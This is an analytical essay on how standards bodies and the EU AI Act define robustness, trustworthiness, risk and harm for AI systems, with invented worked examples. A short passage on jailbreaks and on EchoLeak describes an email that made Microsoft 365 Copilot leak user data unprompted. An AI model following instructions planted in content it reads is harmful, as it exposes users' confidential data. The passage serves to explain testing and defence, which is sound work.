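This compares averages, so a model can pass while getting some cases wrong that it used to get right. It also measures only the drop in accuracy, not the level. With a limit of five points, a model that falls from 95% to 88% fails, while one that falls from 60% to 58% passes, although the first is better on both kinds of data. Reporting the level along with the drop is a simple precaution. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues more broadly that measuring robustness by accuracy and similar scores lacks a theoretical justification.

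### Two models that change places

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two programs that read road signs. Each reads the same signs in clear photos, in photos that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes, and in fog. The numbers below are invented.

| Condition | Model A: correct | Model A: drop | Model B: correct | Model B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photos | 96% | – | 90% | – |
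| Worst-case small alterations | 42% | 54 points | 78% | 12 points |
| Fog | 91% | 5 points | 70% | 20 points |

Model B is more robust to attack and model A is more robust to fog, whether the buyer compares their scores under those conditions or how far the scores drop. If the buyer allows a loss of 15 points, B passes only the attack test and A passes only the fog test. If the buyer allows 25 points, B also passes the fog test.

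A single "robustness score" would hide this. If attacks have weight *w* and fog has weight 1 − *w*, model A scores 91 − 49*w* and model B scores 70 + 8*w*, so B ranks higher whenever *w* is above 21/57, or about 37%. Whoever chooses the weight therefore decides which model ranks higher, and a buyer in a foggy port with no known attackers should probably ignore the score.

### Jailbreaks

For chatbots, robustness often means resistance to jailbreaks. A model that is robust in this sense keeps refusing forbidden requests when users disguise them. Worst-case accuracy can still measure this if testers count a refusal as the correct response. The score is then the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses in every disguise.

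There is no natural *ε* for disguised requests. A disguised request may be ten pages longer than the original, while two requests that differ by only a word or two can need opposite answers, as with "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" Testers can only try the disguises they know, so the measured resistance is an upper limit that can fall when someone invents a new one. If a model withstands ten known attacks on 90 of 100 requests, and an eleventh succeeds on 30 of those 90, its score drops from 90% to 60% although the model has not changed.

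Refusal is also too simple a target, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. Developers usually want the model to refuse some requests and help with the rest, so a better target is behaviour that matches the developer's intent. This connects robustness with alignment, which the Singapore Consensus defines by intended behaviour without stating what pressure that behaviour should withstand.

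For agents, which act through other software, the property that must be robust may instead be the confidentiality of the user's data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A test of whether Copilot refuses harmful requests from its user would not have covered this flaw.

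### What ISO and NIST leave open

ISO's vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues find the same idea in the first part of the 24029 series. No system meets this definition if it is read literally, because some circumstances, such as a power cut, would degrade any system's performance. The older software definition that SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* attributes to a 2010 standard limited the circumstances to invalid inputs and stressful environmental conditions.

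NIST, the US standards agency, uses a looser definition. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, has "a variety of circumstances" instead of "any". NIST took this wording from another ISO document, technical specification 5723, which ISO (2022) dates to July 2022. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022) gives the same month for the vocabulary standard. ISO therefore published both definitions that month, although nothing satisfies the one with "any" and nearly everything satisfies the other, because two circumstances are already a variety.

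NIST also treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms, but Freiesleben and Grote argue that they differ, because a model can generalise well to new data of the same kind and still fail when conditions change. NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimise potential harm to people. Minimising harm is a different property from performance, and a system may have to perform less well to achieve it.

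| Definition | Property that should last | Changes | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | "performance", with no measure named | any | not stated |
| ISO/IEC 25059, as quoted by arc42 | functional correctness | any | not stated |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, stability | the network's output | a domain that the tester defines | a threshold, if the tester sets one |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, 2025 draft | performance, or behaviour that the tester specifies | the tester must document them | the tester must set a threshold in advance |
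| NIST | "performance", and low harm in unexpected settings | "a variety", including unplanned uses | not stated |

The draft third part of the 24029 series shows how to make a broad definition usable. ISO (2025) repeats the words "under any circumstances" but treats them as a general goal involving several related properties. It then divides robustness by domain, the range of inputs a system is meant to handle. For a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, background noise and borrowed English words are inside the domain, and Austrian German is outside it. The tester must record the domain, the changes being tested and, where the method needs it, the expected behaviour. A system counts as robust in a given respect if its loss stays below a threshold the tester set beforehand.

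This is an improvement because a company cannot choose a threshold that it meets after seeing its results. But it can still set a generous threshold at the start. The draft requires a justification for the threshold but doesn't give a number, and a single number for all neural networks would make little sense.

The series also uses some of its narrower terms inconsistently. The 2023 part defines "sensitivity" as the extent to which a network's output varies when its input changes, while the 2025 draft defines it as the ability to keep outputs within a certain range when the input changes. A network with high sensitivity in the first sense could therefore have low sensitivity in the second. According to a note in the 2023 part, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative, which seems to contradict that part's own definition. The 2025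 text is still a draft, so the committee can still change its definition.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act's list of definitions omits all three terms, but it defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which gives some idea of what should stay consistent.

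Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It places the countermeasures under cybersecurity and lists poisoned training data and adversarial inputs ("adversarial examples") as threats.

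*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that adversarial attacks fall under cybersecurity in the Act, although machine-learning researchers usually study them as "adversarial robustness". The wording of paragraph 5 supports this reading, as does Recital 76, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. The recital, reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), describes cybersecurity as protection against malicious third parties who try to alter a system's behaviour or performance.

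Other writers draw the line elsewhere:

- *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists adversarial attacks among the risks that Article 15's "technical robustness" covers.
- *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains robustness in Article 15 as continuing to work as intended when users or third parties try to bypass safeguards. A footnote limits that discussion to adversarial robustness and refers to another part of the paper for the rest, so the disagreement with Nolte and colleagues is partly about labels.
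- *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) gives a definition "referring to the AI Act", the ability to perform reliably under various conditions, that Article 15 does not contain.

Whether attacks on a model are classed as a robustness or a cybersecurity issue can have legal consequences. Under Recital 77, some providers can show that they meet the cybersecurity requirements by complying with a separate EU law on digital products, but this does not cover accuracy or robustness. If attacks on a model belong to cybersecurity, that route may cover them. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity. Engineers who follow ISO's 2025 draft will report their attack tests under robustness, because the draft classes adversarial robustness as a kind of in-domain robustness. A provider can avoid most of these problems by reporting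 the same test under both headings.

The allowed loss is unclear too. Nolte and colleagues contrast the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1 with "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Suppose a second server would cut a hiring tool's failures from one in 1,000 applications to one in 10,000 but double the running costs. The provider could argue that the present level is appropriate, while a regulator could answer that a better one is possible. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits "as possible".

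Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties", so it may not apply to jailbreaks by authorised users, such as a recruiter who tricks the company's own hiring tool into revealing an applicant's medical history. A court could decide that the recruiter had no authority to use the tool in that way, or could treat the case under paragraph 4, which covers faults that arise from a system's interaction with people. The robustness passage in *Regulating AI Agents* includes users but does not discuss how they differ from unauthorised third parties.

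Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular sectors to supply the missing details, with general standards for the shared terms. They argue that providers otherwise have too much room for arbitrary choices. The case is strong for the choice of tests, since a hiring tool and a surgical robot face different dangers. It also explains why legislators left the places open in a law that covers both. (Tamponi and colleagues call the first part of the 24029 series a "harmonised standard" at one point. It is a technical report that European bodies have adopted, and it gives no presumption of conformity.)

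According to a note in the online edition of *Article 15*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I.

### Why robustness is not a kind of safety

Robustness is not a kind of safety by the all-some test, because a model that reliably writes malware, even when the request is full of typing errors, is robust and dangerous. A system can also be safe without being robust. For example, a museum chatbot that gives nonsensical answers whenever a visitor misspells an artist's name is unlikely to hurt anybody.

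ISO's documents support distinguishing robustness from safety. ISO (2021) lists them as separate desirable properties, and ISO/IEC 25059 places robustness under reliability. NIST also discusses robustness under "valid and reliable" and gives safety its own heading.

The best argument on the other side comes from the AI Act. Recital 75 describes technical robustness as resilience in relation to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". One of its examples is a system that safely interrupts its own operation when something goes wrong. A driverless shuttle that stops in thick fog fits this description, but it has failed by ISO's definition because it no longer performs its task. The two descriptions differ in what must be preserved, which is harmlessness in the recital and performance in ISO's definition. Robustness in the recital's sense overlaps with safety but also covers behaviour that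 is merely undesirable, so even in this sense one does not contain the other.

Robustness still contributes to safety whenever someone could be hurt if the system stopped working, as with a tumour detector. An editor should therefore link them as related terms:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | robustness (AI system) |
| Definition | degree to which a stated property of an AI system persists under stated changes |
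| Scope note | State the property, the changes and the loss allowed. Covers accidental and deliberate changes, in inputs or surroundings. For performance under normal conditions, use "accuracy" or another named measure. For training procedures, use "robustness (learning algorithm)". In work on the EU AI Act, index deliberate attacks under "AI security (system protection)" as well. |
| Narrower terms (kinds), by source of change | adversarial robustness; robustness to natural change; robustness to model-induced change, such as applicants learning to game a loan program |
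| Related terms | AI safety (system property); AI security (system protection); alignment (behaviour); jailbreak (language models) |

Under this entry, the seller of the first road-sign program would have to replace "model A is robust" with the complete claim that model A's accuracy falls by 5 percentage points in fog, where the buyer allows 15, and by 54 points under attack.

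## Trustworthiness: a list of properties under one name

Roughly, an AI system is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude people may hold with or without good reason. Official documents usually explain "trustworthy" by listing other properties, such as safety and transparency, so whatever is unclear in those terms is also unclear in "trustworthy". The lists also differ, and they include little about how the properties combine.

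### Three accounts

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

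ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) instead define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Their 2020 technical report on trustworthiness in AI lists twelve characteristics, but only as examples.

| Property | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC examples (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | part of "technical robustness and safety" | "valid and reliable" | reliability; quality |
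| Robustness | part of "technical robustness and safety" | part of "valid and reliable" | – |
| Safety | part of "technical robustness and safety" | "safe" | safety |
| Security | part of "technical robustness and safety" | "secure and resilient" | security; resilience; availability; integrity; authenticity |
| Privacy | "privacy and data governance" | "privacy-enhanced" | privacy |
| Openness and explanation | "transparency" | "accountable and transparent"; "explainable and interpretable" | transparency |
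| Accountability | "accountability" | "accountable and transparent" | accountability |
| Fairness | "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" | "fair – with harmful bias managed" | – |
| Human oversight | "human agency and oversight" | – | – |
| Effects on society and nature | "societal and environmental well-being" | – | – |
| Ease of use | – | – | usability |

A body may have addressed a subject that is marked with a dash. NIST treats human oversight as something an organisation must arrange, not as a characteristic of the system. ISO's 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, which ISO says covers "a selected set" of characteristics, includes robustness.

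The lists also combine properties of a system, such as accuracy, with properties that only a person or an organisation can have, such as accountability for the system's mistakes. If a bank stops reading customers' complaints, its loan software becomes less trustworthy on the expert group's list, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Whose expectations count

The ISO wording is so general because it had to suit many committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee for information technology, an advisory group met online seven times between December 2018 and September 2019. It collected material on trustworthiness from across the field, picked out the common elements and proposed the definition for all the committee's subgroups, whose subjects range from cloud computing to bar codes.

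Under this definition, the stakeholder's expectations determine which properties matter and how much of each is enough. ISO uses "stakeholder" broadly for anyone who affects a decision or is affected by it, so different stakeholders can expect different things of the same system. With software that ranks job applicants, for example, the employer expects a good shortlist within the hour, while a rejected applicant expects a reason and expects her age not to count against her. The software can meet the employer's expectations but not hers, and the definition has no rule for cases in which stakeholders disagree. The definition does allow for properties missing from the list of examples, such as fairness, when a stakeholder expects them.

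Expectations can also change while the system stays the same. If users come to expect a chatbot to invent some of its sources, it becomes more trustworthy under the definition. An advertisement that promises perfect accuracy can make the same chatbot less trustworthy by raising users' expectations. A drafter could avoid both results by writing "reasonable expectations", and a court could apply that phrase, but two auditors might still disagree about what is reasonable.

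The phrase "in a verifiable way" in the ISO definition adds a separate requirement. Suppose two companies sell identical software for ranking applicants, and only one lets outsiders test it. Under the definition, only that company's product is trustworthy. In everyday usage, a friend who keeps a secret is trustworthy even if nobody could ever find out whether she kept it, and people need trust most when they can't check.

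### Kinds, parts, conditions or evidence

None of the three accounts fully explains how trustworthiness relates to the properties on its list. Four explanations are plausible, and they lead to different ways of scoring a product.

Safety is not a kind of trustworthiness. It fails the all-some test because not every safe system is trustworthy. The museum chatbot that can't cope with misspelt names is safe, but visitors can't rely on it. "Trustworthiness in handling personal data" passes the test because it is the same ability restricted to one subject, but it is a different concept from privacy.

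Fairness and reliability don't count as parts of trustworthiness under ISO's thesaurus standard, because properties fit none of the four classes it allows for the whole-part relation. Reliability would also belong to a second whole, software quality. People who call fairness "part of" trustworthiness probably mean something looser, as when an essay is part of a final grade. On that view, it makes sense to add up the scores for each property, and a high score on one makes up for a low score on another.

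**Conditions.** Each property may instead be necessary for a system to be trustworthy. A high mark on one property then can't make up for the lack of another. NIST comes close to this view when it writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and calls validity and reliability a necessary condition. But NIST also expects organisations to balance the characteristics, and says they rarely all apply in every setting. These views are compatible if the conditions depend on how the system is used. For example, a medical chatbot needs a lot of privacy protection, while a weather model needs none.

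Finally, a property may be evidence of trustworthiness. Detailed documentation, for example, suggests that a developer was careful. Such evidence can mislead, because a company can hire a writer to improve its documentation without improving its product.

Whether a program counts as trustworthy can depend on whether the properties are treated as parts of a total or as separate conditions. Suppose two programs that rank applicants are scored out of ten. Program A gets 9 for accuracy, 9 for fairness and 3 for security, while program B gets 6 for each. If the properties are parts with equal weights, A does better, with an average of 7 to B's 6. If they are conditions with a minimum score of 5, A fails on security and B passes. The second result seems right for a program that might leak every applicant's medical history, because its fairness does not help the people whose records it leaks.

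The number of favourable audit reports doesn't show how strong the evidence of trustworthiness is, because some reports may repeat the same test. Suppose a buyer thinks a program is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and then receives three favourable reports, each three times as likely for a trustworthy program as for an untrustworthy one. If the reports are independent, the odds that the program is trustworthy rise from even to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If the third report only repeats the second auditor's test, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

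| Relation | Adding up scores | Trading one property for another |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | pointless, since one kind would be enough | unnecessary |
| Parts, in the loose sense | possible once somebody chooses weights | allowed at any level |
| Conditions | misleading; compare each score with its minimum | allowed only above every minimum |
| Evidence | combine by strength, and avoid counting the same evidence twice | makes no sense; a weaker sign only leaves more doubt |

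The properties fit the ISO definition best as conditions that vary with the use, because a property becomes a condition when a relevant stakeholder expects it. This reading also allows for the trade-offs that NIST describes, such as the loss of accuracy that privacy techniques can cause when data is sparse. A hospital may reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy for better privacy, as long as the system stays accurate enough for its patients. Because the definition includes the word "verifiable", there must also be evidence that the system meets each condition, such as an auditor's report on privacy.

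The standards bodies are still working on these relations. A group within ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee has compiled a trustworthiness characteristics matrix to compare how the subcommittee's documents describe each property. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that the wider working group cancelled a planned "reference architecture" for trustworthiness in 2024 so that it could first finish an overview of the concepts. The overview reached the draft-standard ballot in 2026. That year the group also decided to set up a subgroup to look for vocabulary gaps between its projects. Another project, ISO's *Information Technology — Trustworthiness ontology*, is at an early stage and is meant to describe the general concept and a framework for relating it to others.

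### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake, whichever properties are on the list. They start from Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trust in this sense depends on the other party's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

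*In AI We Trust* (2020), by the philosopher Mark Ryan, applies this distinction to AI. An AI system has no feelings towards its users and can't be held responsible for what it does, so on Ryan's view people can rely on it but not trust it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" soon after the guidelines appeared, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

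The guidelines partly address this objection. Their glossary acknowledges that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends the term to everyone involved in building and running a system. This works for accountability, which already belongs to people, but less well for a phrase such as "a trustworthy model", which names only the machine.

C. Thi Nguyen defends trust in objects more directly in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). He argues that to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will do its job. A climber can trust a rope this way, and can feel let down by it. Critics can reply that the rope did not wrong the climber, so trusting a rope is still different from trusting a friend.

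Much of the dispute is about ambiguity, which a qualifier would resolve. "Reliable AI" would be a poor substitute for "trustworthy AI" because a program that discriminates in the same way every day is still reliable. The lists include fairness and privacy to exclude such programs. The objection is stronger as a warning that the term can mislead people. Someone who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy may believe that it cares about them, when its maker has only shown that it passed some tests.

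### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024) that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

Nolte and colleagues note that the Act's first article sets out to promote "trustworthy" AI. The Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some uses and allows high-risk systems onto the market if they meet a set of requirements. One requirement is that the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. A system that passes therefore seems to count as trustworthy. Laux and colleagues object that this view of trust is too simple. They reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that it is uncertain whether the Act will succeed in creating trust. People may also trust a system more, or less,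 than it deserves.

Suppose a welfare office uses fraud-detection software that wrongly flags one honest claimant in 1,000. An assessor may find that risk acceptable given the money saved. But a claimant whom the office falsely accused last year, and who waited eight months for an apology, has good reason not to trust it with the software. Another office could have the same error rate but correct its mistakes within a day.

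Defenders of the Act have two good replies. First, the Act uses "trustworthy" to state an aim and does not define it, but providers' duties are in separate articles, so a court can apply them without deciding what trustworthiness is. Second, the Act requires more than acceptable risk. Its rules on logging, transparency and human oversight help people check and correct a system, which is close to what ISO means by "verifiable".

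These replies reduce the legal problem, but they don't show that a compliant system is trustworthy. Acceptable risk is plausibly one condition of trustworthiness, but Laux and colleagues are right that it isn't sufficient. Confusing the two is most likely to matter in advertising, where a company could present compliance with the Act as proof that customers should trust its product.

### The European "AI trustworthiness framework"

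European standards committees have had to turn "trustworthiness" into documents that companies can follow. The main result is prEN 18229, a series of draft European standards (marked by "prEN") called "AI trustworthiness framework". The word remains in the title even though the concept has disappeared from the drafts.

The first plan was for a single framework. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes it as an "entry point" to more detailed standards on seven subjects: robustness, accuracy, data, transparency, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. It was to supply shared terms and concepts, high-level requirements, and a method for adapting them to a particular application. In 2024 the responsible committee, known as JTC 21, declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European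 context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in the committee's work.)

By 2025 the framework had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) listed 23 January and 11 February 2026 as the dates for their public enquiries, when anyone in a member country can comment, but neither enquiry opened on schedule. In March the Serbian standards body registered a third part, "Transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). When Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May, it covered only logging.

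The series now has five parts:

| Part | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | at enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | project began on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | project began on 4 August 2026 |

Catalogues give different titles for Part 2. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a document on transparency. The abstract is almost certainly right. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists Part 2 as "Transparency", as does StandICT.eu. DIN also has new, separate projects for accuracy and robustness, which it would not need if Part 2 still covered them. The entry has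 the same work-item number as DIN's 2025 entry for accuracy and robustness, so somebody probably reused the old record and updated only the abstract.

The catalogues list the split but give no reason for it. The new parts do match the Commission's request for standards, which treats logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items among the ten areas listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The split was most likely made to save time. The standards were late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. With separate parts, the text on logging can proceed before the one on transparency is finished. The Commission may also have asked for changes. It had decided to assess each draft before its enquiry, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)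 reports that Part 1 had gone to the Commission by February, when it still covered three subjects. The Commission may have wanted changes to the two subjects other than logging, as it had for the committee's cybersecurity draft. Both explanations fit the dates, and both may be true.

Other documents were not updated to match. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the same committee, went to enquiry in May still citing Part 1 as the source on logging, transparency and human oversight, although Part 1 was by then a 21-page document on logging. A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness, but Part 2 is a standard on transparency.

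The split also removed most of the framework. In the enquiry draft of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1's clause on terms defines "event", "traceability" and "harm", but not "trustworthiness". DIN's entry for Part 1 still describes the original framework, with its "foundational aspects and characteristics of trustworthiness".

The missing definition hardly matters to a company that must comply with the Act. Part 1 requires a system to record events automatically, and if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. An auditor can check this without judging trustworthiness. The technical basis is partly international, because Part 1 relies on a logging standard from ISO and IEC. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which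 the European text adds the link to the law.

Having five separate standards makes it harder to reach an overall judgement of trustworthiness. They fit the view that each property is a condition for trustworthiness, since a provider has to meet the requirements on each subject. But the series has no common guidance on resolving conflicts between properties, for example when detailed logs make decisions easier to trace but put users' privacy at risk.

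### A scope note for "trustworthiness"

An editor could keep the ISO definition and require writers to fill in what it leaves open:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | trustworthiness (AI system) |
| Definition | ability of an AI system to meet stated people's expectations, in a stated use, in a way that others can check |
| Scope note | State whose expectations, which properties they concern and the minimum for each. Do not use for a total or average score. For people's actual attitudes, use "trust in AI". For the conduct of a developer or operator, use "trustworthiness (organisation)". For a judgement that the remaining risk is low enough, use "acceptable risk". |
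| History note | In the prEN 18229 series, "Part 2" meant accuracy and robustness until early 2026 and now means transparency. Check the date of any document that cites a part by number. |
| Narrower terms (kinds), by subject of the expectation | trustworthiness in handling personal data; trustworthiness in treating groups fairly |
| Related terms | AI safety (system property); AI security (system protection); robustness (AI system); privacy; fairness; transparency; accountability; human oversight |

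## How definitions change as they pass through standards

A standard usually has a clause called "Terms and definitions", and its drafters take most of the entries from earlier standards or from the law that the standard supports. This saves time and makes the new standard easier to read for engineers who know the earlier document. But drafters often edit a definition as they copy it, and a small edit can change which cases the term covers.

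Two drafts from JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act, are good examples. The risk draft, prEN 18228, covers managing the risks of AI systems, and CEN sent it to public enquiry in May 2026. The quality draft, prEN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. It went to enquiry as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) and is now a published standard, EN 18286:2026.

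### Borrowed definitions

When drafters borrow a definition, they name its source in square brackets after it. If they change the wording, they add "modified" and list the changes. In the risk draft, CEN takes "user" from a standard on consumer products, "informed consent" from one on clinical trials of medical devices, and "consultation" from one on health and safety at work.

Many of the other definitions come from the AI Act, and most edits to them are grammatical. The drafters delete opening words such as "means a" so that the definition can replace its term in a sentence, as ISO's substitution rule requires. They also change "may" to "can", because "may" in a standard expresses permission. The Act describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness" after deployment, which an engineer could read in a standard as permission for the system to keep learning.

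The word "modified" also marks much larger changes. In the risk draft's entry for "harm", it introduces a statement that the committee added interference with fundamental rights and deleted damage to property and the environment. A reader who assumes "modified" means another grammatical edit will miss these changes.

The lists omit some changes. ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". CEN-CENELEC's quality draft changes this to "stated and obligatory", but its source line mentions only the removal of "generally implied". The unlisted change from "or" to "and" matters more. If a customer asks in writing for larger type on the screen, the request is stated but not obligatory, so it is a requirement under ISO's definition but not under the draft's. The narrower meaning suits a standard about obeying the law and was probably deliberate,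 but a reader has to compare the two texts to notice it. Both drafts also replace "Union law" with "applicable regulatory requirements" in the Act's definition of "serious incident" without listing the change.

### Two definitions of risk

The most important borrowed term is "risk", which ISO defines in two ways. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to safety in standards, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the AI Act uses almost the same words. The conflict is therefore more between two traditions within ISO, one about running organisations and the other about making products safe, than between ISO and the EU.

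ISO 31000's definition of risk includes good effects as well as bad ones, so it covers the chance that a product sells better than expected. The Act limits risk to harm, whether or not the company loses anything by it.

The two definitions can rank the same problems in opposite orders. Suppose an employer builds its own software for ranking job applicants and worries about two events in the coming year. First, the software may mark down gaps in employment that a disability caused. It would then wrongly reject about 20 of 100 qualified disabled applicants, and the employer sees a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit that costs €200,000. Second, there is a 30% chance that the software will break down in the busiest month. Recruiters would then read the applications by hand, at a cost of €100,000, but no applicant would suffer. (The numbers are invented.)

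| Event | Expected loss to the employer | Risk of harm to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 5% × €200,000 = €10,000 | a 20% chance of discrimination for each of 100 people |
| Breakdown | 30% × €100,000 = €30,000 | none |

An employer that followed ISO 31000 and cared only about money would deal with the breakdown first. Under the Act's definition, the wrongful rejections are the only risk in the table.

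Both definitions would rank the rejections first if the employer made fair treatment one of its objectives, because the rejections would then have a large effect on that objective. ISO 31000 allows this, since it does not restrict objectives to money. But it lets the employer choose its own objectives, whereas the Act requires the employer to count harm to applicants whatever its objectives are.

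The Act's definition also leaves open how to combine probability with severity, and CEN's risk draft notes that severity need not be a number. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. One maker of tumour detectors might accept a missed-tumour rate of 1% and another 3%, and both could follow the standard if they justified their limits.

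### Why the committee could not simply adopt ISO's standards

A European committee can adopt an international standard instead of writing its own. In 2023 ISO and IEC published two documents that looked suitable. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on AI risk, based on ISO 31000.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that existing ISO/IEC work on AI would not be enough for the Act. That work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The paper suggested European product-safety standards as a better model, with additions for software and for fundamental rights.

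ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, but they use the result as one input to their own risk assessment.

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act, said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had considered whether the standard could cover Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

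A new definition of risk alone would not have made ISO/IEC 42001 suitable. According to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), Article 17 of the EU AI Act also requires a strategy for complying with the law, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, provides.

ISO/IEC 23894 also offers only guidance. As the JRC points out, a document that contains only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity.

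JTC 21 still reused some of ISO's work. In the quality draft, it copies ISO/IEC 42001's rules on recording corrective actions and adapts those on the duties of top management. The draft also lists planned European versions of ISO/IEC standards on logging and on testing language software, where the definition of risk matters less. JTC 21 breaks with ISO 31000 more openly in the risk draft. It states in the scope that the draft is not for managing risks that organisations face, and devotes an annex to ISO 31000.

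### "Harm" in the two drafts

Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. CEN's risk draft keeps the part about health and adds interference with fundamental rights, but it counts damage to property or the environment only when that damage can lead to harm to health or interference with fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's quality draft includes harm to health, property and the environment, as well as interference with fundamental rights.

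| Case | Guide 51 | Risk draft | Quality draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot smashes an empty greenhouse | harm | not in itself | harm |
| A chemical plant's control software poisons fish in a stream that nobody uses | harm | not in itself | harm |
| The same software poisons a village's drinking water | harm | harm | harm |
| Hiring software reads an applicant's private messages without consent, and nothing comes of it | no harm | harm | harm |

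The last row follows from a note in the risk draft, under which an interference with a right need not cause "any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". The victim doesn't have to know about it. Compared with Guide 51, the definition has therefore widened to include a new kind of harm and very mild cases of it. "Concept creep" describes this widening, but not the loss of property and the environment, which the definition has mostly dropped.

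The greenhouse case is less clear than the table suggests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so the owner could argue that smashing the greenhouse interfered with a fundamental right, which would bring property damage back into the definition. The draft distinguishes rights that bind private companies from those that bind only states, so the answer may depend on case law that an engineer is unlikely to know.

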